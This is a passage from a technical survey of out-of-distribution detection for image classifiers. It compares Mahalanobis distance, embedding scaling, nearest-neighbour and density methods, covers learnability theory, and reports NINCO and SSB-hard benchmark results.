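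The fit to the model improved but remained imperfect. For SwinV2-B, the squared relative difference between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the rejected known images came from 728 classes instead of 634. The table shows miss rates at 95%, on NINCO alone and averaged over five outside datasets.

| Network | NINCO, before | NINCO, after | Five datasets, before | Five datasets, after |
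|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 98.3% | 59.6% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 69.9% | 61.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 24.2% | 28.9% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of 44 networks | 53.8% | 42.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The contrastive ResNet-50 gained most from scaling. Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together by the angle between their embeddings and ignores length, so the loss does not keep lengths consistent. Scaling helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering its average over the five datasets from 41.8% to 38.9%.

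Scaling improved the average result over the five datasets for 41 of the 44 networks and worsened it for three. Two of the three are vision transformers trained with *augreg*, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their embeddings already varied little in length, and length had no visible relation to the distance, so scaling had little to correct.

Another network shows how much the training recipe matters. It started from the same pretrained ViT-B/16 as the augreg model in the table but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentation. It was slightly more accurate than the augreg model, at 85.1%, but its embedding lengths varied widely and its miss rate on NINCO was 69.8%. Scaling reduced the miss rate to 45.9%, but the augreg model's was 31.3% even without scaling, so scaling evidently recovers only part of what a better-behaved embedding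 would provide.

The third exception, the ordinary ResNet-50, improved on the near-OOD sets, but its average got worse because its miss rate on the far-OOD sets rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. Embedding length may have helped to identify the far-OOD images, and scaling discards it.

Scaling also doesn't reliably fix the blank images. Bitterwolf and colleagues had built 17 *unit tests*, each with 400 simple synthetic images of one kind, such as black images or smooth noise. They count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. Müller and Hein ran the tests on 39 networks before and after scaling. Some of the results were:

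| Network | Tests failed, before | Tests failed, after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CLIP pretraining | 14 | 0 |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 10 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 4 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, no pretraining | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B/16, no pretraining | 14 | 15 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0 | 1 |

Across all 39 networks, failures fell from 354 to 129, out of 663 possible. But 20 networks still failed at least one test, and most of those had not been pretrained on a larger dataset. In these 20 networks, either the embeddings of synthetic images must resemble those of known classes in direction as well as length, or the shared covariance must still fit badly.

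Another way to handle classes with different spreads is to set a separate threshold for each class. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) combines this with scaling to length one. The method measures an image's distance to its predicted class and compares it with a threshold set from images that received the same prediction. In the example with beavers and sea lions, the beavers would get a much lower threshold.

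### Predicting which networks will work

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the known data that predict how well the Mahalanobis distance works on a given network, and two stood out.

*Local intrinsic dimension* is the number of directions in which embeddings vary within a small neighbourhood. In a set with $m$ such directions, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood multiplies the number of points in it by about $2^m$. One can therefore estimate $m$ around an embedding $z$ from the distances $r_1(z), \dots, r_k(z)$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

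$$m(z) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_k(z)}{r_j(z)}\right]^{-1}$$

The study used 50 neighbours and averaged the result over the dataset.

The *within-class spectral slope* describes how quickly the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the shared covariance shrink. It is the slope $s$ of the line that best fits $\log \lambda_i$ against $i$. With 768 directions, the largest variance is about 2,000 times the smallest when the slope is −0.01, but only about 46 times when it is −0.005.

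Networks with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have lower miss rates, for both the plain and the relative distance. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the fewer local directions a network has, the more compact its classes need to be. The product doesn't quite match this interpretation, because lowering either factor lowers the product whatever the value of the other.

They also propose a reason why the slope matters. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions with low variance, so if the variances differ greatly, two known images at the same ordinary distance from the centroid can get very different scores. When the scores of known images are more spread out, the threshold has to be higher to accept 95% of them, and more outside images can score below it.

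The correlation is useful for choosing a network when no outside images are available. It is weaker evidence that changing $m$ or $s$ would improve a particular network, because the networks also differ in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning, and any of these could affect both the geometry and the miss rate.

The product $m|s|$ also cannot be used to predict which outside inputs will pass, because it depends only on known data. A ViT-L/16 in the study missed 60.7% of the images in SSB-hard and 2.8% of those in iNaturalist, although $m|s|$ was the same for both.

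### Scaling the length part of the way

Between leaving lengths alone and removing them entirely lies a continuous range of options. Janiak and colleagues divide each embedding by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

A length of $r$ becomes $r^{1-\beta}$. Lengths stay the same when $\beta = 0$ and all become one when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, lengths of 25 and 100 become 5 and 10, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a twofold one. Negative values of $\beta$ increase the differences. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and outside datasets, and was sometimes negative.

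The procedure for choosing $\beta$ uses only ImageNet images. For each value of $\beta$ on a grid from −2 to 2, it rescales the embeddings, recomputes $m$ and $s$, and plots their product. The product usually rises to a peak and then falls, though for some networks it dips instead. The procedure averages the products at the two ends of the grid and selects the $\beta$ in between whose product is furthest from that average.

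So the rule usually selects the highest product, although networks with a low product do better. Both can be true because a pattern across networks need not hold when one rescales a single network, as Janiak and colleagues acknowledge, but the correlation across networks therefore can't justify the rule. They also argue that a combination of $m$, the slope and the curvature of the spectrum tracks how much the scores of known images vary as $\beta$ changes. Within a network, the median rank correlation between the two was only 0.54, even though they fitted the combination separately to each network. Support for the rule therefore comes mainly from its results.

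The gains from choosing $\beta$ are modest. Across 21 transformers and five outside datasets, the average miss rate was 40.4% without scaling, 37.6% with scaling to length one, and 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$. On NINCO, the rates were 46.5%, 45.0% and 44.5%, respectively. The rule helped with the augreg ViT-B/16. Scaling to length one raised that model's average miss rate from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen $\beta$ gave 35.8%. For a large EVA-02 transformer, the rule's 40.2% was worse than either fixed choice (37.0% and 37.8%).

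These miss rates aren't directly comparable with those of Müller and Hein. Both studies list the same augreg ViT-B/16, but its accuracy is 84.5% in one and 78.5% in the other, so the images were probably prepared differently.

### Too few images for the covariance

Even if every class were Gaussian with the same covariance, the detector would have to estimate that covariance from a limited number of images. Some directions will vary less in the sample than they do in reality. Inverting the matrix gives those directions too much weight, so new images of known classes score higher than the training images did. For Gaussian data with $D$ directions and $n$ training images, the average squared distance is $D$ for the training images and roughly

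$$\frac{D}{1 - D/n}$$

for new ones. With 1,024 directions and ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the increase is below 0.1%. With a separate covariance for each class and 1,200 images to estimate it from, new images would score almost seven times as high as training images. If $n$ is no larger than $D$, the matrix has no inverse at all. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. Ray adds 0.00001 to embeddings of length one, which prevents any direction from getting a weight above 100,000.

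Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this error with 2,000 directions, about as many as in the embeddings of a ResNet-101. They conclude that the detector can recognise outside inputs only beyond a minimum distance. This minimum was 62 with 5,000 training examples (about 3,800 when squared) and 50 with 20,000 (2,500 when squared). By the formula above, new known inputs have average squared distances of about 3,300 and 2,200 in these cases, so the minimum lies just beyond nearly all of these inputs.

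A detector can catch some outside inputs at distances shorter than this minimum. Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated inputs shifted by 8 standard deviations and compared their distances with those of new known inputs. Their test statistic rose from 39 with 5,000 training examples to 154 with 50,000, but it also grows with the number of test inputs, which rose tenfold. After adjusting for that and treating the distances as normally distributed, the AUROCs are about 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.76 for a perfectly known covariance. Most of the overlap in this simulation therefore comes from diluting one shift among 2,000 directions, and only a small part comes from error in estimating the covariance.

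The error ruins detection when there are only about as many examples as directions. In another simulation with 2,000 directions, two classes of 1,000 examples each shared a covariance, and the AUROC fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

Maciejewski and colleagues compared four distances on real images. The Euclidean distance uses no covariance, and a second distance uses only the variance of each embedding coordinate. The other two are Mahalanobis distances, one with a separate covariance for each class and one with a single covariance for all classes. The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100.

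| Distance | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 87.4% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| Variances only | 86.3% | 69.8% | 85.9% |
| Covariance per class | 85.9% | 69.4% | 81.3% |
| Shared covariance | 78.2% | 65.7% | 81.8% |

The shared covariance did worst on both pairs of similar datasets. Estimation error can't explain this, because the shared covariance draws on many more images than the covariance of a single class. Differences in shape between classes may explain why separate covariances did better, but the Euclidean distance, which ignores shape, did better still. One possible reason is that it doesn't magnify the low-variance directions, which Ren and colleagues found uninformative on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. But on house numbers, the Euclidean distance was the worst of the four.

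## Do nearest neighbours or density estimates do better?

No choice of covariance worked best on all these dataset pairs, which raises the question of whether a detector needs the Gaussian model at all. It could instead compare a new embedding directly with the training embeddings, or fit a density flexible enough to follow their shape.

A single Gaussian can fail badly on an irregular class. Suppose that, along one direction, sea lions photographed on land lie around −4 and sea lions photographed in water lie around +4, each group with variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups has mean 0 and variance 17. An unfamiliar animal at 0 therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although only about 2% of sea lions lie within 2 units of it.

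### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a detector that needs neither centroids nor a covariance:

1. Compute the embedding of every training image, scale it to length one and store it.
2. Compute and scale the embedding of the new input, and measure its ordinary distance to every stored embedding.
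3. Sort these distances and take the $k$-th smallest, $r_k$.
4. Reject the input if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With $k = 1$, a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

Without the scaling in the first two steps, the average miss rate on ImageNet was 61 points higher. Known images tend to have longer embeddings than outside images, so two known embeddings can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two known embeddings of length 40 with a cosine of 0.5 between them are 40 apart. An outside embedding of length 20 with a cosine of 0.3 to one of them is 39 away from it, so it looks slightly more familiar. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.18, so the outside embedding is farther away.

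The $k$-th distance is also a rough density estimate. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the input contains $k$ of the $n$ training embeddings, so in $m$ dimensions the density there is about

$$\hat p(z) \approx \frac{k}{n\,V_m\, r_k^{\,m}}$$

where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius one. Ranking inputs by $r_k$ is therefore the same as ranking them by estimated density.

### How much it gains

The table shows miss rates at 95% from Sun and colleagues. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

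| Known data and training | Outside data | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Average of five sets | 37.9% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 38.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Average of four sets | 87.4% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | Average of four sets | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The averages combine very different results on individual test sets. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance missed 9.2% of house numbers, while nearest neighbours missed 24.5%. On photographs of places, the Mahalanobis distance did worse, missing 83.5% against 50.9% for nearest neighbours.

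Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to dropping the Gaussian assumption, and a statistical test rejected normality for each class's embeddings. But scaling the embeddings can also greatly improve a Gaussian detector, as it did on Müller and Hein's contrastive ResNet-50. A fair test of that assumption would have to use the same scaled embeddings for both detectors.

The two approaches are also more alike than they look. For any embedding $z$, the average squared distance to the members of class $c$ is

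$$\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2 = \lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\lVert z_i-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $z$, so within a class this average ranks inputs exactly as the ordinary distance to the centroid does. ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class, so with $k = 1{,}000$ the ball around an embedding among the sea lions must contain most of the class, and the score probably behaves much like a centroid distance. A fur seal whose embedding lies near the middle of the sea lions has plenty of close neighbours, so the detector accepts it.

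### Why distances lose contrast

Nearest neighbours also become less distinctive as the number of dimensions grows. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, start from a result of the 1990s about a random reference point and a list of random data points. If $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the distances to the nearest and the furthest of them, then as the number of dimensions $d$ grows,

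$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}\right] \to 0$$

Points whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1 show why. The squared difference between two points has mean 2 and variance 8 in each coordinate, so over $d$ dimensions their squared distance has mean $2d$ and variance $8d$. When $d$ is large, the distance itself is about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation of about 1. In 2,048 dimensions, the mean distance is about 64 and the standard deviation about 1, compared with 1.8 and 0.9 in two dimensions.

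Ghosal and colleagues give another example, with 50,000 points spread evenly over a unit cube in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains ten of them on average needs sides of 0.9958, because $0.9958^{2048} \approx 10/50{,}000$. The ten nearest points therefore come from almost the full width of the space in every dimension.

Detection can work even when contrast is low, because it depends on how large the shift is relative to the random variation in distance. In the earlier example with 640 directions, two sea lions are typically 35.8 apart, and a fur seal whose coat adds 20 to the squared distance is typically 36.1 from a sea lion, which is too small a difference to be useful. If the fur seal instead differed by half a standard deviation in every direction, the typical distance would be 37.9. That is only 6% more than between sea lions, yet the distance to the centroid would have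 an AUROC of about 99.8%. Irrelevant directions add random variation but no shift, so they dilute a nearest-neighbour score much as they dilute the Mahalanobis distance.

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound for the nearest-neighbour density estimate. Let $\Delta$ be the average true density where known data are common minus the average where they are rare, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the same difference for the estimated density. With $N$ training examples and $m$ dimensions,

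$$\hat\Delta \;\ge\; \Delta - O\!\left(\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + k^{-1/2}\right)$$

For $k = 50$ and $N = 50{,}000$, the term $(k/N)^{1/m}$ is 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.99 in 512. Halving it in 512 dimensions would take $2^{512}$ times as many images. The guarantee is a lower bound, so the detector need not fail even though the guarantee becomes useless in high dimensions. Real embeddings also vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions.

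They train the network so that each class's logit uses only the features that contribute most to it for a given image, then run the nearest-neighbour detector on the resulting embeddings. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the detector's miss rate from 58.3% to 50.1% on near-OOD images and from 18.5% to 15.0% on far-OOD images. The Mahalanobis distance missed 87.7% of the near-OOD images. The energy score on an ordinary network missed 50.6%, so the new training only brought nearest neighbours level with a simple logit-based score on these images.

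### Joining the two distances

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour score uses scaled embeddings from the last layer before classification. The Mahalanobis score uses two numbers from each activation layer, its largest and smallest inputs. These extremes carry information from the whole network, including the overall strength of the signal, which scaling removes from the embeddings.

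The Mahalanobis part fits one Gaussian to the extremes of all the training images, regardless of class, after adding a constant to each variance. The combined score is

$$-\sqrt{n}\,\log r_k \;+\; \log p_{\text{Gauss}}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $p_{\text{Gauss}}$ is the density of that Gaussian. A low total suggests an outside input. The table shows AUROCs for each part and for the combination.

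| Known data | Outside data | Mahalanobis on extremes | Nearest neighbours | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet | near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

On near-OOD images, the combination gained about half a point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and lost 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure comes from an older version of the benchmark that counts iNaturalist as near. On ImageNet-O, another near set in that version, COMBOOD scored 74.1% and nearest neighbours alone scored 75.4%. The larger gains on far-OOD images for CIFAR make sense, because a house number is more likely to have unusual signal strength than an animal that resembles a known one.

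### Fitting a flexible density

A normalising flow also drops the Gaussian assumption. It learns an invertible function that turns the embeddings into a simple distribution, from which it can calculate the density of any embedding. Ren and colleagues tried a single-layer flow on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Its AUROC of 76.1% was about 1 point better than the Gaussian's, but dividing its density by a background density raised the AUROC only to 78.3%, almost 3 points below the relative Mahalanobis distance. Estimation error may be part of the reason, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and the ratio depends on two estimated densities. A deeper flow or more data might do better, but even a perfect density of the known data doesn't guarantee good detection.

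### How a perfect density can fail

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and outside inputs follow $N(2,1)$. Suppose the detector knows the first distribution exactly. The density falls as $|x|$ grows, so ranking inputs by density means ranking them by $|x|$. For a random known input $X$ and a random outside input $Y$, the AUROC is

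$$P(|Y|>|X|) = P\big((Y-X)(Y+X)>0\big)$$

Both $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent because $X$ and $Y$ have equal variances. Each is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt2) = 0.921$. Their product is positive when both have the same sign, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.921^2 + 0.079^2 \approx 0.855$$

The likelihood ratio does better:

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

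It rises with $x$, so it ranks inputs by $x$, and its AUROC is $P(Y>X) = 0.921$. Ranking by density has a lower AUROC because it treats an input at −2 as being as suspicious as one at +2, although outside inputs are almost never at −2.

Density can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the outside inputs instead follow $N(0, 0.25)$, with the same centre as the known inputs but half the standard deviation. We can write $Y = Z/2$, where $Z$ is another standard normal variable. The ratio $Z/X$ then follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives

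$$P(|Y|>|X|) = P\big(|Z/X|>2\big) = 1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2 \approx 0.295$$

This is worse than chance, because the outside inputs cluster where the known density is highest. The likelihood ratio is $2e^{-1.5x^2}$, which is largest at 0, so ranking inputs by it reverses the density ranking and gives an AUROC of 0.705. But it still misses about 90% of the outside inputs at the usual threshold, because the two distributions overlap heavily.

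With 1,024 independent directions instead of one, the squared distance from the centre is about 1,024 for known inputs and about 256 for outside inputs. The AUROC is practically zero for the density and 100% for the likelihood ratio. The outside inputs lie in the same empty interior where short embeddings went undetected in the previous section.

A *typicality* test closes that gap by rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as unusually low. But Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on which feature is measured. A point at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has a very unusual length, but the average of its coordinates is ordinary. The test would also miss a fur seal whose density is typical of sea lions.

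The result also depends on how much detail the density model captures. In another of their examples, the known data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density model that distinguishes breeds therefore makes an ordinary dog look much more suspicious than an ordinary cat, although both are known animals.

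### Density depends on the coordinates

Density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when we stretch or compress the space. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base their argument on the standard formula for an invertible change of coordinates $f$. In one dimension,

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

In the example with $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, suppose we stretch the axis tenfold around 0 and leave it unchanged around 2.

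| Original position | Axis | Known density | Outside density | Outside ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 2 | original | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |
| 0 | stretched | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 2 | stretched | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |

On the original axis, the input at 2 has the lower known density and so looks more suspicious. After the stretch, the input at 0 has the lower known density, even though we can still recover every original position. The likelihood ratio at each input stays the same because the stretch divides both densities there by the same factor.

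Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. To give each input a chosen density $s(x)$, one can use

$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The slope of this function is $p(x)/s(x)$, so the new density is $s(x)$. In several dimensions, changing one coordinate this way is enough. The proof assumes that the known density is positive throughout a convex region, and that $s$ is continuous and stays above some positive constant.

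Holding the data's overall distribution fixed, for example as a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, one can still swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly without changing that distribution.

Ordinary design choices can cause such changes of coordinates. Janiak and colleagues divided each embedding by a power $\beta$ of its length, which is an invertible change for every $\beta$ below 1. With 1,024 dimensions and $\beta = 0.5$, this scaling multiplies the density at an embedding of length $r$ by $2r^{512}$. If one embedding is twice as long as another, its density is multiplied by a factor $2^{512}$ times larger. Even a perfect density model could therefore rank images very differently before and after the scaling.

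Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing an input's density by an explicit background density, as the relative Mahalanobis distance does. Choosing the background means stating a guess about where anomalies lie. Ranking by density alone also relies on an assumption, that outside inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates, because it matches the likelihood ratio only in that case.

Sun and colleagues support nearest neighbours with a theorem that relies on a similar assumption. It shows that their detector makes the same decisions as an estimated version of the optimal classifier if outside inputs occur only where known data are rare and are spread evenly over that region. This assumption fails when a fur seal's embedding lies among those of sea lions.

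### Better fit, worse detection

If density and likelihood ratio rank inputs differently, a less accurate model of the known data can detect outside inputs better. In the example with outside inputs around 2, wrongly centring the model of the known data on −1 raises its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.919, because the model now gives inputs on the right lower density than inputs on the left. Li and colleagues point out that the best centre for detection is infinitely far to the left, where the model no longer describes the known data. The improvement depends on knowing which side the outside inputs are on. If they were around −2, the model centred on −1 would have an AUROC of 0.50.

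Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real embeddings. They started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector, fitted to a ResNet-50's ImageNet embeddings, and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. The model's fit to held-out ImageNet images worsened, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. With the identity matrix, low-variance directions no longer get extra weight, which helps if those directions do little to distinguish the outside images. The experiment used only one network and one outside collection, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's results on house numbers show that low-variance directions can also be the most useful ones.

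A better fit doesn't always improve detection in density models of whole images either. Li and colleagues trained flows of different sizes on photographs of faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The flows that fitted the faces worst detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and used its denoising error as the score. The model, trained on ImageNet, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It often reconstructed the texture images accurately even though it had never trained on them.

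### What learning theory proves

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a better algorithm could learn the right ranking from enough known data. It considers a collection of possible situations, each consisting of a known distribution, an outside distribution and the share of outside inputs that the system will meet. The algorithm sees only labelled examples of the known data. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable with the available decision rules as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every situation in the collection, at a rate that doesn't depend on the situation.

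They prove that detection is not learnable under three conditions:

- The collection allows any share of outside inputs from 0 up to, but not including, 1.
- In at least one situation, the known and outside distributions overlap, meaning that both have positive density on a region of positive size.
- Some available rules have an error arbitrarily close to zero on the known inputs of that situation, and some do on its outside inputs. These need not be the same rules.

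For example, suppose the training inputs come from $N(0,1)$ and the outside inputs from $N(2,1)$. If half the inputs come from outside, the best rule rejects everything above 1 and misclassifies 15.9% of inputs. If a tenth come from outside, the best rule rejects everything above 2.1 and misclassifies 7.0%. A threshold of 1 would still misclassify 15.9% when a tenth come from outside, and a threshold of 2.1 would misclassify 27.9% when half do. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule is better.

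The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outside inputs, but it has a similar problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn the best AUROC for all possible distributions if the available scores include two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. For example, suppose the outside inputs could be around +2 or around −2. Ranking by $x$ gives an AUROC of 0.921 in the first case and 0.079 in the second. Ranking by $|x|$ gives 0.855 in both, which is a sensible compromise but not the best possible score for either case.

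"Not learnable" means that no algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best one in every situation, but detection can still perform well. In this example, the compromise lowers the result by less than 7 points.

Removing the overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. For the fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues analyse, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but the guarantee applies only as the amount of training data grows towards infinity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection without overlap can remain unlearnable even under a weaker, *non-uniform* definition of learnability.

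The results are more favourable for far-OOD inputs. The nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible error as the training data grow if a fixed minimum distance separates the outside inputs from the known ones, the space of inputs is closed and bounded, and the known classes are learnable. Fang and colleagues say that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, which may make detection unlearnable. They conjecture that detection can be learnable despite overlap in special cases with several known classes, but they leave a full theory of near-OOD detection as an open problem.

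Photographs of fur seals and sea lions overlap little, but their embeddings can overlap heavily if the feature extractor discards the difference between the two animals. Neither a nearest-neighbour score nor a density estimate computed from those embeddings can recover that difference.

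## How many near-out-of-distribution images get through on the benchmarks?

Researchers have to measure how much the embeddings of lookalikes overlap with those of known classes, and their results vary widely. The lowest miss rate that Müller and Hein report on the hand-checked NINCO set is 18.4%. A Mahalanobis detector on another network missed 98% of the fur seals, one of NINCO's classes. Much of this variation comes from differences between networks and classes, but some comes from how researchers chose and sorted the test images.

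### How researchers built the tests

The small-image test uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each as the outside set for the other. Both come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs, so their images look similar and differ mainly in class. Zhang and colleagues add a second near-OOD set, Tiny ImageNet, after removing 1,203 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. They tune each detector's settings on outside images whose categories don't appear in the test, so they avoid the advantage Lee and colleagues had from tuning on house numbers.

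The largest near-OOD set for ImageNet is SSB-hard, the harder half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its makers chose the classes from the larger ImageNet-21K by their distance from the training classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The version that Zhang and colleagues use has 49,000 images in 980 categories.

ImageNet-OOD, the set from Li and colleagues' Oracle experiment, also draws on ImageNet-21K. It is easy to confuse with ImageNet-1K-OOD, a set of 50,000 images from 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet-21K classes.

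NINCO is much smaller, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 35 classes from a collection of wildlife photographs and seven from a collection of food pictures, and gathered the rest from other datasets and websites. They first used dictionaries and biological classifications to check that no class fell under an ImageNet label. Then they looked at every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of an object from a training class. They also removed doubtful cases and images without the animal itself, such as pictures of tracks.

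The people checking the images couldn't remember all thousand classes, so they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image. This may have made them slightly better at spotting objects that this kind of network recognises than objects it misses.

### Scores in 2023

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published the following AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They are now mainly of historical interest, but many later papers still use them as a baseline. The near-OOD AUROC is the average over SSB-hard and NINCO. The far-OOD AUROC is the average over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs.

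| Score (2023, ResNet-50) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 76.99% | 86.38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| Softmax confidence | 76.02% | 85.23% |

The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on the near sets. Nearest neighbours had the highest far-OOD score of the four but did worse than softmax confidence on the near sets, so a detector's performance on unrelated images doesn't reliably predict its performance on images that resemble the training data.

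The best near-OOD result in the study was 82.16%. It came from a ResNet-50 trained on distorted and blended copies of its images (AugMix) and scored with ASH, which modifies the network's activations before computing a score.

### Newer detectors on the same test

Müller and Hein got their 18.4% miss rate on NINCO with *Mahalanobis++*, which scales every embedding to length one. They used it on ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The average miss rate for this pairing over the two near-OOD sets was 31.2%, which implies about 44% on SSB-hard. The lowest average in their comparison was 28.1%, for ViM on the large EVA-02 transformer. That pairing missed 21.4% of NINCO, so it must have missed about 35% of SSB-hard.

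Work from 2026 has raised near-OOD scores on smaller networks by a few points. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace distances with ranges. They split each class's training images into clusters, about 35 per ImageNet class, and define a box for each cluster by the smallest and largest value of every feature. A new input's score for a class is the number of its features that fall outside that class's best-fitting box. The final score is the average across classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

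With the ResNet-50, this method, BBAS, had a near-OOD AUROC of 78.6%, less than 2 points above the relative Mahalanobis distance. The gains were larger on two transformers:

| Score (near-OOD AUROC) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 73.5% | 76.8% |
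| BBAS | 82.3% | 83.0% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance scored about 24 points higher on ViT-B/16 and 20 points higher on Swin-T than on the ResNet-50, so the 55.44% in the 2023 table reflects that network as much as the detector. The network also matters when comparing other results, such as the CORE score on the larger Swin-B, which averaged 87.0% over the same two test sets.

BBAS can catch an input with many slightly unusual features, but it misses the same kind of input as the distances do. If every feature of a fur seal image lies within the range of some cluster of sea lions and the classifier is certain of "sea lion", the score is almost zero.

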